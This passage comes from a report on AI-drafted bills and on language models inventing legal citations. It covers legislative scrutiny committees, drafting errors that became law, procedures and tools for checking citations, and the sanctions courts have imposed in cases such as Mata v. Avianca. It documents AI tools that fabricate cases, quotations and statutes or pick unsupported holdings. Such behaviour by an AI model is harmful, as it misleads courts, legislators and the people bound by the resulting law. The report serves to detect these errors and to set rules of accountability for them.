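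One person who had advised the office on the technology, whom Politico did not name, said the office spends more time fixing AI-drafted bills than it would spend drafting them from scratch. This is plausible. An attorney who starts from scratch asks what the sponsor wants and writes that down, while one who starts from a finished draft has to work out both what the sponsor wants and whether each provision is there for a reason. But the evidence is testimony from interviews, and nobody has published a measurement of the hours.

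The interviews may also make AI drafts look worse than they are on average. One staffer told Politico that people who use AI tend not to mention it. If so, attorneys will recognise the bad AI drafts by their mistakes and take the good ones for human work. Burke testified in March 2026 that he was "bracing for AI to expand our workload", but he also said that text from outside the office often takes significantly longer to review, whether a person or a computer wrote it. The fair comparison is therefore between AI drafts and drafts from lobbyists or junior staff. The office could make this comparison by asking every client where a text came from and logging the hours that attorneys spend on it.

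The reported errors are only those that people noticed. According to Politico, no bill that either chamber has voted on is known to have been written entirely by AI, so the interviews reveal little about what would happen to such a bill later. They do suggest a problem besides errors in the text. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* notes that staff who draft with AI don't have to learn the issue as deeply. The office's attorneys will question these same staff about the bill.

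### What scrutiny committees look for

Drafting offices serve the people who want the law, while a scrutiny committee serves the parliament and its members had no part in writing the text.

The UK's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments has members from both Houses and examines statutory instruments, which are mostly regulations and orders that ministers make under an Act. The UK Parliament lists nine grounds on which the committee can report an instrument. They include doubt about whether the minister had the power to make it, an unexpected use of that power, retrospective effect without clear authority, unjustifiable delay in publication, a meaning that needs explaining, and defective drafting. A catch-all ground covers anything else except the merits of the policy.

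The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments regularly finds faults in the instruments it examines. Its *Thirty-eighth Report* (2025) covers five reported instruments, its *Thirty-ninth Report* one and its *Fortieth Report* two, all within three weeks of November 2025. Over a longer period, Parliament's database lists 754 instruments under *Drawn to the special attention of the Houses by the Joint Committee*. Parliament also lists 361 instruments that the committee reported for defective drafting, nearly half of that total, though the two counts come from different dates. Calculating how often the committee reports instruments would require the number it examined, and that rate would still leave out the faults it missed.

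Departments repeat their mistakes. In a reply to the committee, the UK Government acknowledged that defective drafting and failure to follow proper legislative practice were the most common grounds for reporting an instrument. It had asked departments to review their internal checks, especially where the committee had reported a department several times for the same thing. The committee can't amend or block an instrument, and many are already law when it reports on them. The department then has to make another instrument to correct the first.

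The House of Lords has two more such committees. The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee also reads instruments, but it goes further into policy, asking for instance whether an instrument is likely to achieve its stated aim. The Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee reads bills while Parliament can still change them. It looks for provisions that would give ministers too much power to make law, or Parliament too little control over how they use it.

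The Public Bodies Bill of 2010 listed in its schedules a large number of public bodies that the government wanted to abolish or merge, and it would have let ministers abolish a listed body by order. Parliament can normally only accept or reject an order, not amend it. Schedule 7 named about 150 further bodies that the government had no settled plan to change. Ministers could have moved any of these onto the other lists by one order, then abolished it by another. In effect, Parliament would have given up its usual control over whether these bodies exist without hearing a case against any of them.

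The committee found the fault in that provision by following the power from one clause to the next and asking what a minister could do with it. The fault would have existed even if every word had been clear and every cross-reference correct. The committee reported that the powers, as drafted, were not appropriate to delegate. The Lords Constitution Committee also criticised them, as did many members in debate. The government removed Schedule 7 in 2011.

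The committee also has some influence over bills it never criticises. The UK Government's guide *Handling a bill in Parliament* tells drafters to consider which powers are likely to interest the committee. A count of the committee's reports therefore understates its effect.

A committee of Australia's Senate has scrutinised bills since 1981. It checks whether a bill intrudes too much on personal rights, or makes people's rights depend on loosely defined official powers or on decisions that nobody can review. It also checks whether the bill delegates too much lawmaking power or gives parliament too little control over how that power is used. If the committee has a concern, it usually writes to the minister for an explanation.

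### Two mistakes that became law

The US tax act of December 2017 contained a mistake known as the "retail glitch". When a business spends money on a building, it usually has to spread the tax deduction over many years. Before the act, the deduction for certain improvements to shops, restaurants and leased premises was spread over 15 years. Congress meant to merge these categories into one and keep the 15-year period. It also wanted to let businesses deduct the whole cost of many investments at once, and the act allowed this for property with a deduction period of 20 years or less.

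The act deleted the old categories, but Congress left out the line giving the new one a 15-year depreciation period. Improvements therefore fell under the default 39-year period for commercial buildings and no longer qualified for the immediate deduction. A shop that spent $390,000 on refitting its interior should have been able to deduct it all in the first year, saving $81,900 at the 21% corporate tax rate. Under the act as written, it could deduct about $10,000 a year, which saves about $2,100.

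The explanatory statement that accompanied the final bill described a 15-year period, so there was little doubt about what Congress intended, but the Treasury followed the words of the act. Congress added the missing line in its coronavirus relief law in March 2020 and made it apply as if it had been there from the start. By then businesses had gone more than two years without the deduction.

Congress passed the tax act about seven weeks after its introduction, which surely made the omission harder to catch. But a missing line is hard to notice even in a slow review, because every line that is present can be correct. Someone who worked out the tax on one refitted shop would have found this omission in a few minutes.

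The other mistake, in the Affordable Care Act of 2010, nearly undid a health insurance program. The act created exchanges, marketplaces where people buy insurance, and offered tax credits to people with modest incomes who used them. Each state was to set up an exchange, and the federal government would do so where a state did not. But the provision on credits covered insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". By 2015 the federal government was running the exchanges for 34 states, so under a literal reading of the act, no one in those states could get credits.

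Four residents of Virginia, one of the 34 states, sued. They didn't want to buy insurance, and without the credit, insurance would have cost them so much that the act would have excused them from buying it. Two federal appeals courts issued opposite rulings on the question on the same day in July 2014.

The Supreme Court decided the case, *King v. Burwell*, in June 2015, holding by six votes to three that the credits were available on federal exchanges too. The majority pointed out that the act required the federal government to set up "such Exchange" where a state had failed to, which suggests that the federal exchange stands in for the state's. Under the literal reading, a federal exchange would also have had no customers, because the act defined the people who could use an exchange as residents of the state that established it. And without credits, the insurance markets in states with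 federal exchanges might have collapsed, which Congress can hardly have wanted. Justice Scalia objected in dissent that the Court was rewriting the law, and that repairing it was a job for Congress.

The repair left the four words in place and changed how courts read them. People who had worked on the act told The New York Times in 2015 that the phrase was left in by accident when different versions of the bill were merged. The House and Senate can usually remove such remnants when they settle on a final text. In 2010 the House had to accept the Senate's version almost unchanged, because Senate Democrats no longer had the votes to pass a revised bill in the ordinary way. Opponents of the act then read it far more closely than its supporters had.

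### Who can explain the wording

Reviewers catch errors best when they can compare the draft with another text. An editor checks a cross-reference against the section it points to, and a scrutiny committee checks an instrument against the Act meant to authorise it. They are likely to do these checks about as well on an AI draft if they have time. They are worse at noticing that a line is missing or that two provisions of a long bill conflict, and there is little reason to expect such errors to be easier to catch in AI drafts.

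Other review steps only work if someone can explain why the draft is worded as it is. The Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments has to give a department the chance to explain itself before reporting an instrument. Departments send the Lords committee on delegated powers a memorandum justifying each power in a bill. A drafter's bracketed question is useless unless someone knows the answer. A model that chose the word "dwelling" in section 1 can just as easily generate a reason for it, so the sponsor still has to decide whether to adopt that reason.

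TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's principal tax drafter for much of the postwar period, questioned staff about their policy choices and the alternatives before writing any statutory language. That practice weakened from the mid-1990s, when the House tax committee began to require a full text before it would debate a proposal. When a chatbot turns one sentence into a bill, this questioning doesn't happen.

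TaxProf Blog suggests that AI might recover some of what Congress has lost if staff used it in a back-and-forth, rather than as the only step between an idea and a bill. Before generating a draft, a staffer could use a model to go through the House office's questions about scope, enforcement and timing, then send the office the answers along with the draft. The attorney reviewing it would then know whether the sponsor had deliberately left out the District of Columbia or overlooked it.

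## Checking that cited sources exist and support the text

Only the sponsor can explain why a draft covers dwellings and not shops, but a reviewer can check the draft's citations without anyone's help, because the sources are usually public. A bill or ordinance tends to cite only a few authorities, such as its enabling law and the acts it amends. The preamble to a regulation, or a compliance analysis, may cite dozens. The procedure is the same for all of them:

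1. List every citation in the draft, with the sentence it supports and any words it quotes.
2. Find each source in an official database and check that the name, number and date match.
3. Compare each quotation with the original, word for word.
4. Read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the sentence.
5. Confirm that the source is still in force.

A program can list the citations, look them up and compare the quotations with the sources. It can also flag a repealed statute if the official database marks repeals. A reader with legal training has to decide whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it, and whether a later amendment or ruling matters for the draft.

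### Carrying out the steps

Citation-checking programs recognise citations by their form, such as "section 12 of the Water Act". They will skip a sentence like "the courts have consistently held that customers own their meters", which refers to court decisions without naming any. Someone should read the draft once just for such sentences and ask for a source for each.

The reviewer should never ask the model that wrote the draft to supply the source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two New York lawyers cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the judge and the other side questioned them, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions. The judge attached one of the fakes to his ruling. UNC Law Library's *Handling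 Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main commercial legal databases, then added the full text of the fake, with links from it to other fake cases. They removed it within days. For a statute, the safest source is the text the government publishes.

A citation can also combine parts of two real sources. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The decision at page 348 of that volume is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A reviewer who searched only for the numbers would find a decision and might accept the citation.

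Comparing quotations with their sources is mechanical, and a program should ignore trivial differences such as "factchecking" and "fact checking". Deciding what to do about a false quotation is harder. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants pointed out that a brief contained invented quotations, and the lawyer responsible filed a corrected version the next day. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, an Oregon court called it a coverup when lawyers deleted fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases supposedly supported. When a citation fails the check, the reviewer therefore has to find a real source for the sentence it supported or remove the sentence.

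To find out whether a court decision is still good law, lawyers use a citator, which tracks how later courts have treated the decision. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that citators come with paid subscriptions, though the non-profit Free Law Project is building a free one. For a statute, the reviewer reads the current official text and then looks for amendments that have passed but not yet taken effect. The relevant date is the day the new law starts to apply, which may be months after the check.

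### What courts have noticed

Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The table covers the 50 decisions Charlotin listed for 9 to 23 January 2026. The shares add up to more than 100% because one filing can contain several kinds of error.

| Error | Decisions | Share | What catches it |
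|---|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 47 | 94% | Looking up the source |
| Real source, misdescribed | 17 | 34% | Reading the passage |
| False quotation | 10 | 20% | Comparing the words |
| Outdated source | 2 | 4% | Checking what is in force |

Fifty decisions are a small sample. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in 933 (42%) of the 2,203 matters in the whole database in October 2026, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

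The database has grown quickly. It held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill reports that the database's own page listed 2,184 as of 10 October 2026. The total was 2,334 by 23 November, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

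The newest figures, however, show a decline. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, but some of it may be due to delays in finding cases. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390, while the database grew by 1,622 between late December and late November. About 230 of the additions must be older decisions that Charlotin found late, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

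An invented citation reaches the database only if the judge or the other side notices it, the judge writes about it, the decision becomes public and Charlotin finds it. Even the last condition affects the total. At the start of June 2026 Charlotin had 1,058 US cases. Within a few days of that, Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797, by UNC Law Library's count. Nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text, so we can't calculate an error rate from any of these totals. Charlotin told Robert that "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered", which may be right about the cases that courts catch.

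The mix of errors in the court decisions is probably skewed too. An invented case is easy to prove because a search finds nothing, while proving that a real case was misdescribed takes an hour of reading. In the Colombian test described earlier, citations to real law that did not support the claim were about 28 times as common as citations to law that did not exist. In the court decisions, invented sources are the more common error. The test figures are for citations and the court figures are for whole filings, but the gap is so wide that judges have very likely missed many misdescribed sources.

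Counting every citation in a set of documents avoids this problem. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 were invented. A legislature could do the same for all the bills and explanatory documents of one session. This would produce a real error rate and cover statutes, which barely appear in the court data. Only one of the 50 January decisions involved a misdescribed legal rule rather than a misdescribed case or document. Models do invent statutes, however. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) relays a count of at least 25 cases there this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, including nonexistent statutes.

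### How often AI tools get citations wrong

The best-known measurement, now somewhat dated, comes from Magesh and colleagues. They put more than 200 legal questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, three commercial research tools that retrieve documents from a legal database and then write an answer from them. Vendors had advertised some of them as free of hallucinations. The researchers registered their design in advance, so they could not adjust it to suit the results. Karp and colleagues report that the study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. An answer counted as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so these rates cover much more than invented cases.

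To measure how often ChatGPT invents cases, Liu and colleagues gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of its free default model, released between 2023 and late 2025, and checked more than 8,000 citations. A citation failed if the case did not exist or the name did not match the reference. The failure rate fell from about 25% for the oldest models to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also included more citations in each document and cited more obscure cases, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so the current rate may well be lower, but the rise after 2024 is a reason to measure each new model before relaxing the checks.

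*Commit or Abstain?* tests what language models do when the right source is missing. Each question shows a passage from a US court opinion that cites a case, with the description of that case's holding removed, and the model picks the holding from a list. In 1,670 of 5,314 questions, the researcher replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. They were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, and larger ones may do better. Missing sources are common in drafting. For example, a council may ask for the article that authorises its ordinance when there isn't one.

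### Automated citation checkers

The simplest checkers only look up citations. The Free Law Project's service extracts the citations from a brief, compares them with more than 18 million in CourtListener, its free database of US court records, and flags any it cannot find. Hicks points out that a match shows only that a case exists and where to read it.

A failed lookup is also weak evidence that a source is fake, because no database of court decisions is complete. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) reports that automated lookup agreed with human labels on 46% of a hand-checked sample, partly because it could not distinguish invented sources from those missing from its databases. The researchers therefore sent all 31,980 citations that failed the lookup to a language model that could search the web.

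Liu and colleagues built a more ambitious checker, in which a language model reads an excerpt from a brief and lists its citations, quotations and claims. The model marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then chooses an action, such as searching a legal database or the web, or opening a decision, and updates the list after every action. It stops when it has settled every item or after 30 steps.

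The researchers tested the checker on excerpts, mostly from briefs filed before 2022, when AI text was unlikely, and planted errors in half of them. They scored it on 390 excerpts it had not seen. Running on GPT-5, it caught 84.4% of the errors. It found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misdescribed cases, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. About six in ten of its flags were false alarms. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, run on Opus 4.8 with the same kind of database access. About three quarters of its flags were right, but it missed 37% of the errors.

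A careful draft contains far fewer errors than this dataset, where about a quarter of the citations had a planted one, so in real use an even larger share of the flags would probably be false, as with detectors of AI text. Some of the false alarms in the test occurred because the checker treated a citation's absence from the database as proof that it was wrong. Of 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, the checker flagged 25.0% when it ran on GPT-5 and 65.9% when it ran on the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. But it also found more than ten typing errors that the human authors had missed, including a reference to volume 587 of the Supreme Court's reports that should have been to volume 567.

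In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested whether models can tell if a source supports a sentence. Fourteen model configurations received a passage and the text of the cited source. They detected the mismatch 93% to 100% of the time when Verma had swapped in an unrelated case. Detection fell to 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs when Verma had changed only the page within the right case. The models tended to accept any page on the right topic. Some of the misses may not be errors, since the new page can also support the sentence, and legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

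Verma did not test statutes, but the same mistake is easy to make with them. A draft can cite the wrong section of the right act, just as it can cite the wrong page, and neighbouring sections are nearly always on the same topic. If a draft cites the section on replacing meters when it needs the section on paying for them, a checker that matches topics would accept the citation.

A checker that rejects citations more readily makes more work for the reviewer. On court opinions, GPT-4o flagged 60.6% of the wrong pages but also rejected 34.9% of the sound citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 36.5% of the wrong pages and rejected only 4.1% of the sound citations. In a document with 38 sound citations, GPT-4o would raise about 13 false alarms and Claude Opus 4.6 one or two. Neither model is good enough to replace a reader at this step. A drafting office could still use such a checker to decide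 which passages to read first, as long as its staff also read the passages the checker approves.

Charlotin also sells a checker, PelAIkan, and attaches its reports to some entries in the database. A few good catches don't show how accurate it is, because they leave out the errors it missed and the sound citations it wrongly flagged. An office considering any checker can test it by planting errors in an old bill whose citations staff have already verified.

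### Invented sources in government documents

Policy documents, unlike lawsuits, often have no opposing side that gains from exposing a fake citation. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI hallucinations embarrassed governments after AI-written text or citations had slipped into official or semi-official documents. Well-known examples of government texts with fabricated sources include South Africa's draft AI policy and Deloitte's report for the Australian government. Government lawyers have had the same problem in court, and one of the 50 January decisions concerned a California prosecutor.

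Policy papers mostly cite research, so a legal database is little help in checking them. The reviewer has to find each study on the publisher's or journal's own site. Finding the title in another paper's reference list is not enough. Yin's audit found that journals and preprint sites had caught only a fraction of the invented references, so a reference that a drafter copies from a published article may be invented too.

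Reviewers also need a rule for what counts as a fake citation, or two of them will report different numbers for the same document. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* offers a workable one. It counts a citation to a real study with the wrong year or journal as real but in need of correction, and a real title paired with another study's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists.

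An invented study in a policy paper does more damage than a misprint because it may be the only support for a claim that later becomes a legal duty. By the time a bill reaches its reviewer, the policy paper may be a year old and the claim may be repeated without its footnote. The reviewer should therefore check the sources of any policy paper the bill relies on, even if the bill itself cites no research.

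### Why a sample is not enough

A busy reviewer may be tempted to check a few citations and trust the rest. Suppose a document has 40 citations and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{40} \approx 0.87$$

An error rate that sounds low thus leaves at least one error in about seven out of eight documents. In practice errors probably cluster, because a model that is weak on a subject will get several citations on it wrong. Fewer documents would then contain an error, but the faulty ones would contain more.

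Now suppose that exactly two of the 40 are wrong and the reviewer checks ten at random. The chance that the first error is outside the sample is 30 in 40, and the chance that the second is outside it too is then 29 in 39. The reviewer finds one or both with probability

$$1 - \frac{30}{40} \times \frac{29}{39} \approx 0.44$$

If two of a document's 40 citations are bad, a reviewer who checks ten at random will miss both more than half the time. A 95% chance of finding at least one would require checking 31, and at that point it makes sense to check the other nine.

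A program can look up all 40 in almost no time. Reading is slower, but at ten minutes a passage, 40 passages take less than seven hours, which is reasonable for a text that will bind a whole city. Some documents are much longer, and the longest brief that Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations. For a document that long, the office should still look up every source, but start the reading with the citations that have legal effect, such as the enabling law and any act the draft amends. If a sample of the rest turns up even one error, someone has to read them all.

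### Article 61

The sample ordinance cites one outside source. Section 5 names article 61 of the State Water Services Act as the council's authority to make the ordinance. The reviewer opens the official text of the Act and finds that it ends at article 48.

A failed search for article 61 leaves almost no doubt that the act lacks it, because the official text of an act is complete, whereas a failed search for a court decision would leave some doubt. The reviewer should still check earlier versions, since legislatures sometimes renumber an act. If an older version had an article 61 on the powers of councils, the model probably learned from an outdated text, and the same power may still exist under another number. If no version had such an article, the model invented it.

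Someone has to read the Act's 48 articles and look for one that gives the council power over meters. Asking the model for the right article would be quicker, and it would very likely supply one, but the number might be another guess, and even a real article might not grant that power. If no article does, the council has no power to pass the ordinance without a different enabling law.

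## Court orders and professional rules that require checking

In US courts, the person who signs a filing is responsible for every authority in it, no matter who or what wrote the text. This principle long predates AI. Courts agree that it covers invented citations but disagree about whether AI requires extra rules.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury he suffered on a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote the response, but his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court. LoDuca declared under penalty of perjury that the response was true. According to Judge Castel's sanctions opinion in *Mata v. Avianca*, LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited.

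Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven by name. Judge P. Kevin Castel could not find several of them either, and ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz had been unable to find the full text of one case, *Varghese*, but assumed that ChatGPT had got it from somewhere. "I just never thought it could be made up," he testified. LoDuca responded to the order with an affidavit, also written by Schwartz, that attached excerpts of the fake decisions. LoDuca and Schwartz began to admit what had happened only in late May, more than two months after Avianca's lawyers had questioned the cases.

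Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* reports that they also had to write to each judge they had falsely credited with a decision. Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the truth early on. He did not object to lawyers using AI, but said existing rules already gave them a "gatekeeping role" over the accuracy of what they file.

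### Standing orders, court rules and general duties

The main existing rule is Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have a basis in law, and a judge can punish a breach. Professional ethics rules cover many of the same duties. In Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, the American Bar Association applied its model ethics rules to generative AI. The opinion covers competence, confidentiality, supervision, fees and communication with clients, according to Bad Faith's *What New York actually decided about AI in legal practice*. The association's opinions are only advice, and courts and state authorities are responsible for disciplining lawyers.

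Some judges set more explicit requirements in standing orders, which apply to every case before a particular judge. In May 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked what it wrote. Paykin (2026) reports in *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* that about 16% of federal district and magistrate judges had some kind of AI order by February 2024. The requirements vary. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Judge Broderick's order in New York calls for disclosure and links to a sample certification, and the judge may strike a document filed without the certification. Bloomberg Government describes a court-wide order in the Southern District of Texas that only warns people to check AI output.

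Lawyers disagree about whether these orders are becoming more common. Paykin writes that most judges have since withdrawn their orders, narrowed them or let them lapse. But Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025) describes a trend toward mandatory transparency and lists rules from individual New York judges. A lawyer in New York still has to look up each judge's requirements.

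The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, considered a rule like Starr's order for everyone who files there. It received 13 public comments, many arguing that lawyers already had a duty to be accurate. In June 2024 the court declined to adopt the rule, but warned that "I used AI" would not excuse an offence.

In February 2026 the same court considered another such case, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. Elrod (2026) lists 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in a single reply brief. The lawyer first claimed to have relied on publicly available versions of the cases. The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the invented quotations. They fined her $2,500 and said the penalty would probably have been lighter if she had been more candid. Chief Judge Elrod wrote that the problem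 was getting worse, but that existing rules were "well equipped" to deal with such cases. Both can be true, because rules may be adequate for punishing lawyers afterwards and still do little to prevent errors.

### What signers promise in Florida and New York

Two states adopted rules in 2026 that focus on citations. The Supreme Court of Florida's *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case SC2026-0673, changed the rule so that everyone who signs a filing also promises that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The change took effect on 15 June. Several of the state's judicial circuits (regional trial courts) had been requiring lawyers to disclose AI use and certify accuracy. A companion order ended those requirements and barred new ones, because they varied from circuit to circuit.

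New York's rule took effect two weeks earlier. The Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) sets a policy against requiring disclosure and offers a model rule that individual judges may adopt. Anyone who uses AI to prepare a paper must review it carefully and check for themselves that it has "no fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material".

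| | Florida rule | New York model rule |
|---|---|---|
| Which filings | All | Those prepared with AI, if the judge adopts the rule |
| Disclosure of AI use | No; local courts may not require it | No |
| What the signature certifies | The authorities exist and are accurately cited | Someone reviewed the paper, and it contains nothing fabricated |
| Possible penalties | Reprimand, contempt, costs, dismissal and others | Sanctions or other remedial action |

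The Florida rule requires the signer to promise that the cited authorities are real, but it does not say how to check them. Another promise in the same rule holds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge", but the one about authorities has no such qualification. A lawyer who checked carefully and still missed a fake has therefore broken the rule, although the court can choose not to punish them. The New York rule also requires a review. In practice the Florida rule is easier to enforce, because a judge only has to look up the citation and does not need to find out whether the lawyer used AI.

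Neither text clearly covers a filing that misdescribes a real case. "Accurately cited" may mean only that the name, number and page are correct, or it may also mean that the case supports the sentence citing it. In New York, an invented quotation is surely fabricated material, but a wrong summary of a real decision arguably is not. In the Colombian test, this kind of error was far more common than nonexistent law. Older duties still apply to it, so a lawyer would not entirely escape responsibility, but neither rule explicitly requires the signer to read the case.

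### Real cases with false quotations

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) concerns this kind of error. A court-appointed lawyer was appealing his client's sentence. A staff member uploaded documents to CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that owns Westlaw, and the lawyer spent six hours working on the draft it produced. The judges became suspicious because the brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results".

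Three quotations in the brief did not appear in the sources cited, though all the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a sentence increase in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. A program that only checks whether cited sources exist would have missed these errors. The judges held that a lawyer must verify every citation, even when the tool comes from a trusted legal publisher, and that leaving the supervision to staff was not enough.

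The lawyer admitted the mistake at once and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. The court still refused to pay him for the appeal, removed him from the case, and sent its opinion to the state bar and to its own chief judge for possible discipline. His client had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

Penalties vary widely. Kegler Brown, a law firm, compares *Farris* with a Seventh Circuit decision from the same week and concludes that the courts agree on the duty to verify but not on how harshly to punish a breach. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. Some later penalties have been much larger. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, two lawyers who cited more than two dozen fake authorities (Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, *Sixth Circuit Sanctions Attorneys for Fake Citations*) had to pay over $100,000 (Dinsmore & Shohl, *6th Circuit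 Court of Appeals Issues Six Figure Sanctions*). In 2023 Colorado's disciplinary judge suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, but he had to serve only 90 days if he completed two years of probation.

Judges usually treat people without lawyers more leniently than they treat lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York state cases over one year where judges had to deal with false material. Six involved people representing themselves, and judges were not imposing large fines on them.

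The size of the fine matters if lawyers weigh it against the cost of checking. Suppose checking a brief takes seven hours at $300 an hour, or $2,100. If the only risk is a $2,500 fine, skipping the check saves money on average unless the chance of being fined is above 84%. With a $100,000 fine, the break-even chance is about 2%. The calculation leaves out lost clients and a public ruling naming the lawyer, which may well deter lawyers more than a small fine.

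Courts increasingly order lawyers who file fake citations to pay the other side for exposing them, which gives opponents another reason to check citations. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### England, Canada and Australia

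In 2025 the English High Court heard together two cases involving invented citations, *Ayinde v. London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*. By Paykin's account, the judges held that lawyers' existing duties to the court and to their regulators were sufficient grounds for discipline, and did not impose a general duty to disclose AI use. The judges warned that guidance alone was not enough to ensure that lawyers met those duties, and called on the leaders of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

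Canada's Federal Court requires disclosure only where AI created or generated content in a document. Its notice, revised in May 2024, exempts tools that only criticise a person's writing or suggest changes to it, so a lawyer who asks a chatbot for objections to a draft does not have to disclose that. Canadian and Australian courts have also punished fake citations under their ordinary rules. In *Zhang v. Chen*, a Canadian court made a lawyer personally pay the other side's costs.

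### Invented authorities in judges' own rulings

In a Northwestern University survey released in March 2026, more than 60% of responding federal judges used at least one AI tool in their work, and around 22% did so weekly or daily. The Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026), which reports the survey, also describes three judges who admitted to errors from AI. One, Julien Neals of New Jersey, blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT without permission.

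The best-documented case is a July 2025 order by Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi, which temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. The appeals court found that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, cited declarations from four people who may not exist, and attributed to the law four phrases that appear nowhere in its text (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*). Anyone could have caught the last error by searching the statute for those phrases.

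Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft, which was then issued by mistake without the usual review. The state's lawyers pointed out the errors within two days. Wingate removed the order from public view and replaced it with a backdated, corrected version that still cited a case that does not exist. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out a later order blocking the law, partly because it thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. It gave the case to another judge but did not punish him. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

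A New York bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to knowingly or recklessly rely on fabricated legal authority in a ruling. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November 2026 and hopes to pass it in the 2027 session. Using AI would not in itself be misconduct. Post-Journal's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) lists exceptions for good-faith interpretation and for minor errors that the judge can quickly correct. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many authorities were fabricated, whether they affected the outcome, and what checking procedures or training the judge had. Unlike the Florida and New York rules for filings, the bill explicitly covers serious misdescriptions of real sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026).

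It is hard to say what counts as reckless. Neals and Wingate both blamed someone junior. A judge who did not know about the AI use could argue that they had no reason to suspect anything. Whether they were reckless would probably depend on whether their office normally checked citations before issuing a ruling.

### Do special rules reduce errors?

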